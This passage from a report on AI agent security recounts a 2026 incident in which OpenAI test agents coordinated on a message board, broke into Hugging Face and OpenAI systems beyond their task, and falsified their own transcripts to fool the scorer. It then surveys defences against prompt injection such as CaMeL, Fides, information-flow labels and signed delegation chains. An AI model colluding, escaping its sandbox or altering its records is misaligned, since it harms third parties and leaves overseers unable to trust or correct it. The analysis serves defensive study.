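Some experiments that could help the group required an agent to risk failing its own task. For example, an agent might disable the program it was supposed to break into, to see whether the system would replace it with an easier version. It might also end its run early and arrange for information about the scorer to reach the board afterwards. The main organiser appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little computing time left and urged them to volunteer.

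The recruiters' case depended on the mistaken belief about the scorer. Agents called themselves "poisoned" once they had seen a flag obtained by a forbidden route, because they expected to fail whatever they did next. Several agents reasoned along the following lines, though the numbers here are invented. If an agent has a 2% chance of passing, giving up its run loses 0.02 expected passes. If the experiment raises the chances of 200 other agents by a tenth of a percentage point each, the group gains 0.2 expected passes, ten times as many. But a poisoned agent could have passed by submitting its flag, so those that gave up their runs lost far more than they believed.

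One agent hesitated and tried to delay its experiment by two hours. Another replied that it had nothing left to lose and that the result would help hundreds. The first agent then wrote that going ahead had the best expected outcome for the whole group, although Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

This arithmetic works only for an agent that gives weight to other agents' success. An agent concerned only with its own task would have let others take the risks and used what they learned. Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding, though agents did prefer work that also helped with their own tasks. OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate with other agents through an official tool, and believes the model carried this habit over to settings without one. Such training could explain why agents cooperated without any bargain or threat, but testing this was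 outside the investigators' remit.

### What the agents gave as their reasons

These models write out their reasoning before acting, and OpenAI gave the investigators this text. An AI model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour on 11 July. Most agents gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
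| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The classifier labelled learning about the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or earlier attempts as the main motive for about 30. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels closely, and warn that the two motives were often hard to separate. The reasoning text is also only partial evidence of what caused an action. Their conclusion still differs from that of OpenAI, which describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal.

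The difference affects what would prevent a repeat. If the agents mainly wanted solutions, keeping solutions off outside servers would remove most of the reason to attack them. It would help less if the agents already had the flags and were looking for a way to make them acceptable, because they might then have attacked any company that seemed to hold information about the scorer.

In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents declined to take part. In one exchange, an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and invited objections. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first agent dropped it. Agents could therefore spread ethical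 limits through the board as well as cheats, but these limits rarely changed what agents did.

No agent tried to alert a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job or that they had no way to do it, and none looked for a way.

### Records that some agents had altered

Some agents falsified parts of their own records. Wijk and colleagues found evidence of this in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed. The agents' stated purpose was to deceive the automated scorer, but investigators depend on the same records.

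Every falsified passage that the investigators found was a small and obvious test. They saw no sign that an agent had used the technique to hide a large part of its activity, and they would have expected to find some intermediate cases if one had. But a successful falsification would be hard to find, and their search missed at least one known case, so 7% is probably an underestimate. Because agents can falsify transcripts, investigators need to compare a transcript with a second record to establish what an agent did.

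The message board partly served this purpose. The investigators took a random sample of 100 messages and, for 93 of them, found the exact action in which an agent had written the message. This is good evidence that they had most of the relevant agents, but the check doesn't cover actions that left no trace on the board. Agents could also have altered the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had already gained administrator access to the service that stored it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed much of it.

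The two accounts also appear to disagree about how far the tampering reached. OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but the investigators saw falsified outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the monitors use logs other than those transcripts, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

### What six days on site could establish

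OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation. It agreed on seven questions with the investigators, including which models took part and whether agents concealed their actions. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It did not cover the first message boards in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, how training had produced the behaviour, or how well OpenAI responded.

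OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, whereas the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. For the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, which later turned out to cover only about 30% of the agents' activity. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied an almost complete set for the third visit. They discovered the falsified records only then, so a report based on the first selection would have missed one of the main findings.

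Most transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The model made mistakes, such as omitting a large amount of data from a draft chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a misleading description, the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

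GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught no deliberate lies in its analysis but are not confident that they would have noticed any. This matters more for rare behaviour that only the model searched for, such as attempts to deceive people, than for the basic counts, because the messages can be checked directly.

### How independent was the investigation?

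Critics made several of these points in comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the investigators' post on the forum LessWrong. One argued that the work "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could redact it and refuse to invite the same people next time. Others objected to the narrow scope and to the use of a model from the incident to analyse it. Another noted that agents were already coordinating in the only June transcript the investigators saw, so the investigators could not tell from their records how the coordination began.

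A reply in the discussion pointed out that root causes were outside the agreed scope. The report, published before these criticisms, gives a fuller answer. In it, the investigators write that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew they risked discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. They acknowledge that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but stand by their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the credits.

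This answer concedes the critics' main point about incentives. But the investigators published findings that were awkward for OpenAI, including a different account of the motive and the discovery of altered transcripts, so their report is fairly strong evidence on the questions they were allowed to examine. OpenAI's control over those questions was probably a more serious limit than its redactions, because the excluded periods and causes are the ones that would show whether July was an isolated case. The alternative at the time may have been no outside account at all. Platformer noted that OpenAI was not required to make this much detail public.

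### Better containment or better motives?

OpenAI names four behaviours that contributed to the incident: the agents cheated to get a passing score, persisted with seemingly impossible tasks, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. When the company reviewed an earlier training run, it found that complex cheating and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had become more common as training went on. In some cases, training had rewarded such behaviour.

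OpenAI also blames gaps in its safeguards. It is isolating sandboxes more strictly and cutting off their routes to the internet. It now requires automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. Staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models for reporting broken tasks or stopping safely, and to teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models while it made some of these changes.

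OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the company had used this incident to improve its monitors, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would handle a different one. Detection was also only part of the problem, because an alert in June had already led staff to a message board and they let the test continue. The 30-minute rule addresses that failure more directly than a better monitor would.

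Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that some researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of misbehaviour by agents and to have the most serious cases investigated, ideally by outsiders. Investigators would mainly try to establish what motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

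The early July rebuild of the download service supports this view. OpenAI erased the board and closed the routes it knew about, but within two days of the restart, agents had found new routes to the internet and started new boards. As long as they had impossible tasks and a strong tendency to keep going, they responded to a closed route by looking for another. The episode is evidence against patching individual holes. It doesn't show that stricter isolation would also have failed, because the repair left all the agents connected to the same service.

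Changing a model's behaviour also has limits. In early tests, OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers use. That would cut 700 attackers to about seven. But OpenAI measured how each model behaves, which doesn't settle what a large group would do. One agent founded the main board, and one found both the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face. The number of agents taking part might fall by much less than the individual rate if the few remaining attackers could still recruit others, or by more if they were too few to keep a board going.

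### Was it collusion?

Collusion, as defined earlier, requires coordination, harm and a broken rule. The agents clearly coordinated, since they assigned work and waited for one another's approval. They harmed Hugging Face, a third party, and they harmed OpenAI, their principal, by breaking into its systems and undermining the test it had given them. Whether they broke a rule is slightly less clear, because the instructions limited each agent to the specified flaw, but OpenAI seems to have relied mainly on the sandboxes to keep agents from communicating. Still, the agents that described the attack as out of scope understood that it was against the rules, so the incident fits the definition.

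Unlike the hotels in a cartel, the agents on the board could do little to punish one that left, and some gave up their own chance of passing and got nothing in return. They also made little effort to hide the board from people, and most of the evasion investigators found was aimed at automated checks.

Some of what happened fits other explanations better. One agent's decision to resume its attack after another's go-ahead was closer to subversion, because a stranger's message had replaced its principal's instructions. "Peers doing it" resembles the copied cheating in Vaid's experiments. The agents' shared mistake about the scorer came from a common source, the paper about the test. Some similar behaviour also arose without contact. Two agents independently started message boards on 8 July, and two others separately invented personal mailboxes for the board.

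Interaction between the agents probably amplified a tendency they already had individually. On 13 May, an agent in a training run used an exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a missing file, apparently without help from others. The board increased the scale of such behavior by making one agent's discovery available to hundreds. The outside investigators could not measure that effect by cutting the link between the agents, because they had no access to the main model. OpenAI has since deactivated the model and closed it even to its own researchers.

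## Can system design limit the harm a subverted agent does?

OpenAI responded to the July 2026 incident partly by isolating its agents more strictly, a measure meant to work whatever a model is inclined to do. This approach also applies to prompt injection. If an instruction planted by a hotel takes over the traveller's agent, software outside the model can still limit which files the agent opens, whom it contacts and how much it spends.

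*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, Gray Swan and several universities, argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats an app. Training a model to resist injection still helps, but a guarantee requires a separate program, called a reference monitor, that checks each proposed action against a policy before the action takes effect.

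### Giving an agent less to misuse

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its current task requires. If the system in the earlier invoice example had limited the task to reading, the planted request could not have reached the payment service. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, uses "blast radius" for the harm still possible under such limits. It advises them to focus on effects that an agent can complete before anyone else has to make a decision.

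These limits hold only if every route passes through the monitor. Anthropic's Claude Code required a person's approval for many commands that could send data out, but mistakenly exempted one, so a planted instruction could make Claude Code run that command and leak secrets from a developer's computer. The download service that linked OpenAI's agents in July was another unguarded route.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule of thumb, based partly on an earlier warning by Willison. In a single session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

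- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world

If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve the agent's actions. In Meta's example, a travel assistant reads web pages and holds private details, so a person confirms every reservation or deposit, and the assistant opens only web addresses from trusted sources. The limit to trusted sources matters because Ayush Paul's attack on Claude's web tool relied on links in pages the tool had already fetched.

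The rule is coarse because it applies to a whole session. Once an agent with private data reads one untrusted page, it needs approval for every later message, even those unrelated to the page.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control applies the limits to individual pieces of data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a version for agents that they built at Microsoft. Each value carries a label with two parts, its trust *t* and the set *R* of people who may read it. A value is untrusted if an outsider could have written or altered it. When the software combines two values, it joins their labels, an operation written ⊔:

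(t₁, R₁) ⊔ (t₂, R₂) = (t₁ ⊔ t₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

A derived value carries a label that combines the restrictions on all its inputs. The value is untrusted if any input is untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read it.

A policy then determines which labels each action accepts. Costa and colleagues use two basic rules. The trust rule allows a consequential action only if the choice of action and its arguments are trusted. The secrecy rule allows the agent to send information only to people permitted to read it. Designers can relax the trust rule for particular arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for an email but accepting untrusted text in its body.

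Suppose the traveller tells her agent to "send the notes to the address in this file", and a stranger wrote the file. She wrote the notes herself, and only she and her colleague Ana may read them.

| Step | Value | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent receives the request | The request | Trusted | Anyone |
| 2. It opens the notes | The notes | Trusted | The traveller and Ana |
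| 3. It opens the file | The file's text | Untrusted | Anyone |
| 4. It extracts the address | The address | Untrusted | Anyone |
| 5. It tries to send the email | The address and the notes together | Untrusted | The traveller and Ana |

The first four steps run because they send nothing out. The monitor blocks the fifth because the recipient's address is labelled untrusted. The address inherited that label from the file and would keep it even if a model had rewritten the address. The monitor doesn't check whether the file looks malicious, so rewording the attack doesn't help the attacker.

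The trust rule also blocks an honest request when the file contains Ana's real address, even though the email satisfies the secrecy rule. The traveller can solve this by typing the address herself. If she types a stranger's address instead, the email satisfies the trust rule but the secrecy rule blocks it, unless the designers count her request as permission to share the notes.

Language models make labels harder to track. Anything a model reads can affect anything it writes, so the safe course is to give its output the most restrictive label in its context. Once the file's text enters that context, every later action is untrusted, including an email to an address the traveller typed. An agent that works this way can soon do very little. CaMeL and Fides avoid the problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

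### CaMeL: plan before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, uses two models and an interpreter. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program to carry out the request. It never receives the tools' output. To interpret untrusted text, the program passes it to a reading model, which has no tools and can only return a value. The interpreter runs the program line by line, records which values each new value came from, and checks every tool call against the policy.

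For the traveller's request, the program would open the notes, open the file, have the reading model extract the address and send the email. Instructions in the file can't add a step, because the planning model finished planning before the program opened the file. But they can make the reading model return the attacker's address, and the program would then send the notes there. The policy has to stop that email, as it did in the table.

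CaMeL therefore offers two kinds of protection, which *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls control-flow integrity and data-flow security. Planning in advance provides control-flow integrity by fixing the possible actions and their order. Data-flow security protects the values those actions use and depends on the policies.

Control-flow integrity assumes that the request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. A hostile tool description would reach the planning model directly. There is also no proof that CaMeL's interpreter tracks every label correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies flaws through which secret data could affect an agent's behaviour without the labels recording it.

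### Fides: hide the text behind a name

Fides, a system by Costa and colleagues, lets the planning model choose one action at a time, as an ordinary agent does. If a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, Fides stores the data and shows the model only a name for it. The model can pass that name as an argument to a later tool call, and Fides substitutes the hidden value when it makes the call. The conversation keeps its trusted label because the untrusted text never enters it.

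Some tasks require the planning model to know something about the hidden text. Suppose the traveller asks her agent to add an event to her calendar if any of her last three emails proposes a meeting. Fides can have a separate model without tools read the emails and answer only yes or no. The planning model sees that answer and decides whether to continue. If it does, a second query extracts the date and names into another hidden value, which goes straight to the calendar. The answer is still untrusted, but a yes or no can hardly contain an instruction, so a policy may accept it where it would reject free text.

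Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking of this kind can enforce explicit secrecy. This means that if the sequence of tool calls from any run is applied to two sets of data that differ only in their secrets, an outsider who sees only the public results can't tell which set was used. But the property does not cover what the outsider might learn from the agent's choice of calls or their timing. If an agent books a clinic after reading a private message, the booking itself reveals something about the message. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because a stricter property would forbid almost every public action once an agent had read anything secret.

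The proof assumes the model is deterministic (the same input always produces the same output), which is often untrue in practice. The wider security argument also assumes that the labels are correct and that the user's messages, the model and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

### How much useful work is lost?

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the workplace chat service Slack. To test security, it plants instructions in the data that tools return. Costa and colleagues ran an ordinary agent and Fides on it, with and without policy checks, using GPT-4o. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack, and the number of successful attacks in separate runs.

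| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| Fides, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| Fides, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

With checks on, Fides completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent, averaged equally across the four settings. But it completed 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for an ordinary agent with no protection.

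Costa and colleagues reported zero successful attacks after reviewing the attacks by hand and excluding some that AgentDojo had counted as successful. A few of these were actions that the policy permitted, such as posting a chat message without links. Zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, though planted text may still have had some effect. They also labelled a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but in real use nobody knows in advance which fields attackers will choose.

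Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each three times. With policies off, it completed 66.7% of the runs with GPT-5.2 and 70.8% with MiMo-v2.5. With policies on, it completed 37.5% with either model. Among the attacked runs that finished, five of 622 attacks succeeded with policies off and none of 588 with them on. The policies reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half and stopped very few attacks, because planning in advance had already defeated most of them. In two thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attacker needed an action that a plan for the user's task would never contain. An attacker who knew about CaMeL could concentrate on the remaining third, so the policies are probably more useful than these figures suggest.

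*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a separate run on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, which keeps the ordinary step-by-step loop, completed 59. Both sets of CaMeL results come from developers of rival systems, who had less reason to tune it, and tuning matters. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL works reasonably well only if someone adds a description of each tool's output format. For comparison, their unprotected agent completed 88.7% of the same 97 tasks with the newer GPT-5.5.

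Part of the loss is due to the models, and that part is shrinking. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, a model that reasons before it answers, Fides's lead over the ordinary agent with checks rose from 8 to 16 points. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered scores by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They did not turn on any data policies, so these figures measure only the loss from planning in advance.

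Better models can't recover the rest of the lost task completions, because some requests conflict with the policy. Several AgentDojo banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the trust rule forbids. TypeGuard, a 2026 system that enforces similar policies through a programming language's type checker, completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them. Garby and colleagues quote its developers as explaining that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

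Randori, an agent built by Garby and colleagues, lets a plan declare that it will trust a particular untrusted value, which they call endorsement. With its labels always on, Randori completed 75% of the banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice the rate of CaMeL with policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. The 75% is uncertain by about 19 points either way because the sample of tasks is small. Removing endorsement lowered the completion rate by about 10 to 13 points for the two models they retested.

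Randori also has a stronger proof than Fides. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that in any plan without endorsements, changing data an observer may not see does not change the probabilities of what the observer does see, except by affecting whether the program finishes. Endorsing a value weakens the protection of trust but not of secrets. The proof depends on people labeling the data sources correctly and putting checks in the sensitive tools.

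Planning in advance is much harder for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, since it normally looks at the screen before every click. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL by having the planning model write out responses to many possible screens beforehand. The average plan contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo. The protected agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

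### Who writes the policy, and who approves exceptions?

A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, but an agent gets a new task in every conversation, and the task may change along the way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this one of the main obstacles to applying older security methods. Someone has to turn "sort out my trip" into exact rules about files, recipients and payments. A model could draft the rules, and the paper proposes proving mathematically that they enforce the intended constraints. But enforcing a policy perfectly doesn't help if the policy is wrong, and checking that it matches what the user meant is still an open research problem.

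The data also needs labels. Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, even though someone may since have shared it more widely. An organisation could let a filter mark documents as trusted if it finds no injection in them, but the guarantee would then depend on a classifier that attackers can fool.

The work may be smaller than this suggests, because general rules can cover many cases. Costa and colleagues covered all of AgentDojo's tools with three generic policies, and an email program or a bank could supply default labels for its own data. Newer research extends what policies can cover. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds rules that apply to a whole run, whereas CaMeL's policies apply to one moment at a time. Such a rule could require that every reservation the agent starts ends in a confirmation or a cancellation. *Flowsh* (2026) brings information-flow control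 to the shell, the program through which many agents run text commands.

Companies can already use some of these methods. Microsoft has published a tutorial on Fides. In its guide, OpenAI tells companies to ensure that untrusted content can never authorise a sensitive action by itself. It recommends task-specific permissions and independent approval, but does not prescribe labels like those in CaMeL or Fides.

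When a policy blocks a legitimate action, the system usually asks the user to approve it. People who see many such requests stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Meta acknowledges that a design can follow its rule and still fail because someone confirms a warning without thinking. Approval is therefore most useful when it is rare and specific. The traveller can check a request that shows the full address and the notes, but not a general request to allow email. Labels can reduce the number of requests, because the system needs to ask only about actions that break a rule. Randori makes its endorsements while planning, before it has read any untrusted data, so planted text can't cause it to add one.

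### Harm within permitted actions

A monitor can't prevent harm that its policy allows. In an example from OpenAI that involves no attacker, an invoice agent notices that a subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it. The policy permits the vendor and the amount, but the renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. OpenAI proposes limiting the agent's authority to the task it was given and requiring separate approval for new commitments.

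An attacker can also work inside a valid plan, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In their example, a malicious advertisement looks like a cookie notice, and the agent clicks on it because its plan includes closing cookie notices. Policies on labels don't help much when an agent operates a screen, because "click here" has no fixed meaning that a rule could refer to. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to check, but they also built attacks that exploit weaknesses in both defences. So these defences are probabilistic, like the filters that protect ordinary agents.

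Both of Randori's failures belong to this group. The user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers encountered the same case and excluded it from the attacks they aimed to stop. A label records that a stranger could have written the file, but it can't show whether the user would want the payment. She has let whoever controls the file decide what the agent pays. The designer can forbid such requests, ask her to confirm the payment details or accept the risk.

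In the Fides design, text planted in an email can still make the reading model return an empty or misleading summary, which the agent then sends to the right person. A stricter policy could require the message text to be trusted too, but then the agent could not summarise email from strangers.

### When agents hand work to each other

A system of several agents has more attack paths to guard than a single agent. Yang and colleagues want anyone describing a defence to state which attack path it closes, what it can observe, when it can intervene, which parts it trusts and how the system recovers. They consider closing whole paths and recovering after an attack to be the main unsolved problems.

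*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, September 2026) compares how well several defences limit harm in a system of six agents that analyse financial documents: an orchestrator and agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. Paul and Nandy wrote 50 versions of each of 14 types of attack and tested them with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. For each type, they report the highest success rate among the three models. An attack succeeded if the target agent did something outside its permitted role. At first, the agents' only defence was written instructions to reject unauthorised requests.

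| Defence | Attacks through user input | Through tool results | Through messages between agents | Through the orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checks on all text entering or leaving an agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited to each agent's role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
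| Monitoring for unusual communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together cut the overall success rate of attacks from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting each column by its number of attack types also gives 31.2% at the start but 3.2% at the end, a discrepancy they don't explain. The reduction is large either way, and no single defence came close to it, because each barely reduced the success of at least one route of attack. Least privilege is meant to stop agents from using tools outside their role, and limiting tools blocked every such attempt in the tests, though it did little to stop agents from being hijacked.

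The improvement from signed messages is surprising, because a subverted agent can put a valid signature on a harmful message, as any key holder could on the July message board. The record of origin sent with each signature may explain the improvement, but Paul and Nandy did not test signatures and origin records separately.

The test covered only one system with older models, and the two researchers who ran it had also proposed the defences. They refined their attacks against the original instructions and then tested the defences with a fixed set of attacks, so the figures do not show what an attacker could achieve by adapting to the defences. They report that the defences added 225 milliseconds to a run of 4.8 seconds and that the text checks raised false alarms 2.3% of the time. They do not report how many ordinary tasks the protected system completed.

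Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether agents that each run CaMeL are safe together. They connected an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all using GPT-5.2, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address. The orchestrator and database agent kept to their plans, but the orchestrator included the summary in its request to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent messaged Julie and also emailed the applicants' details to the outside address.

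Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another. They prove that in any system with at least two such agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data shape an agent's plan. The proof assumes that a user can ask any agent to use its tools and pass on the results, which is how people ordinarily use such systems.

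Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each handoff into an instruction and a set of hidden values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the values keep their labels when they reach the next agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacked cases for each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against the separate CaMeL agents had crossed a handoff. Almost all the successes without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, so these attacks are too weak to test the newest models properly.

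On the industrial maintenance tasks, the protected handoffs lowered performance by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. The guarantee covers systems in which every agent takes instructions from exactly one parent. It does not yet cover agents that share a memory, or peers that message each other, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Every agent also has to run the interpreter, and the traveller can do little to ensure that when a travel company operates the other agent.

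## How can an agent show who it is and on whose authority it acts?

The traveller can't inspect the travel company's servers to see whether its agent runs multi-CaMeL's interpreter, so her own agent needs evidence it can check from outside. The payment service also needs evidence, because the agent requesting money may be several handoffs away from the person paying.

"Agent identity" covers three questions that people often confuse: what software the agent is (which model, with which tools and instructions), who is responsible for it, and what it is allowed to do now. The travel company may be a genuine business running exactly the software it describes, but still lack permission to charge the traveller's card. A thief's agent can also present a valid permission that the traveller gave to someone else.

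### Signatures, tokens and cards

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, which are large numbers that software generates together. The owner keeps one key private and publishes the other. Software combines the private key with a message to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that message. The check fails if even one character has changed. The signature doesn't identify the holder, so someone also has to link the public key to a name, for example by publishing it at a web address that only the travel company controls.

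Software attaches an access token to a request to show that it has permission. Many services issue tokens through OAuth, the standard that lets a person allow an app to see their calendar without giving it their password. A token usually has a scope (the actions it permits), an expiry time and an audience (the service that should accept it). Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that a thief's requests look legitimate to the service. A safer design ties the token to a key, so that the holder also has to sign each request with that key.

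A signature on an agent card shows that nobody has altered the card since the key's holder signed it. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the client still has to decide whether to give work to the organisation behind the key. The list of skills on the card is only the publisher's claim.

### Evidence of what is running

An agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out. Attestation of the agent's software is meant to reveal this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the usual method, which relies on a protected area of the processor that even the computer's operating system can't read or change. The processor computes a hash of the software loaded there, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. It then signs a report containing the hash with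 a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The other party checks the signature and compares the hash with that of an approved version. The result is reliable only if the hardware, the list of approved versions and the manufacturer's security are reliable too.

In principle, the travel company could use such a report to show that its agent had started with the right interpreter. Omega, the system described in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), gives the user a single report along with the result. The report covers the agent's code, its models, the user's input and the result itself.

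Attestation is harder when a request passes through a chain of agents. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulation that compares an agent's model, tools and standing instructions with approved versions just before the agent runs, and refuses any mismatch. But it doesn't repeat the check for agents that the request reaches later, and the comparison happens inside the same program and produces no signed report that an outsider could verify.

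A fingerprint also covers only what an agent loaded, which may not predict what it does next. An approved model keeps the same fingerprint after reading a malicious hotel listing. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) therefore proposes attesting an agent's behaviour. Its system, AEGIS, checks whether the actions it observes satisfy constraints derived from the agent's authorised job. Someone has to get those constraints right, which is the same problem as writing a policy for CaMeL or Fides.

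### A $500 budget passed down a chain

Suppose the traveller allows the travel company's agent to spend $500 from her card. That agent passes $300 of the allowance to a booking agent, which asks the payment service to pay a hotel $280.

| Signed by | Given to | Spending limit | Valid until | Further handoffs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller | The travel company's agent | $500 | Friday 18:00 | 2 |
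| The travel company's agent | The booking agent | $300 | Friday 12:00 | 1 |
| The booking agent | The payment service | Request for $280 | | |

The payment service first checks the traveller's signature on the text that sets the $500 limit and names the travel company's key. It uses that key to check the next link, which names the booking agent's key, and then uses the booking agent's key to check the request. The booking agent can't raise the limit because it can't produce the traveller's signature on the altered text.

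The service also has to check that authority only shrinks. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a scheme in which a central policy engine signs the tokens, states the rule precisely. A permission may derive from a parent permission only if

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

where the letters with a prime mark belong to the new permission. Both permissions must cover the same action *a* and resource *r*, here a payment from the traveller's card. The budget *b* and the expiry time *e* may not grow, and the number of further handoffs *d* must fall each time. *AGENTCAP* counts its budget in calls, but the same inequality works for dollars. Since the rule holds at every link, no agent in the chain can ever have more authority than the traveller gave, and the chain can't go on forever.

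Checking each link separately is still not enough. The travel company's agent could also pass $300 to an agent that books trains. Both permissions are smaller than $500, but together they come to $600. The payment service therefore has to keep a running total for every link and allow a payment of *x* only if

x ≤ min(L₁ − S₁, L₂ − S₂, …)

where L is a link's limit and S is what agents have already spent under it. The hotel payment passes, because the smaller of $500 and $300 is $300. The traveller's link then has $220 left, so the service has to refuse a train booking for $280 even though the train agent has spent nothing from its own $300. If both requests arrive at the same moment, the service must also reserve the money for one before it considers the other. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that does this for both single payments and overall limits, then issues a credential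 that works only once. With several payment services, they would have to share the totals.

### When a middle agent rewrites the purpose

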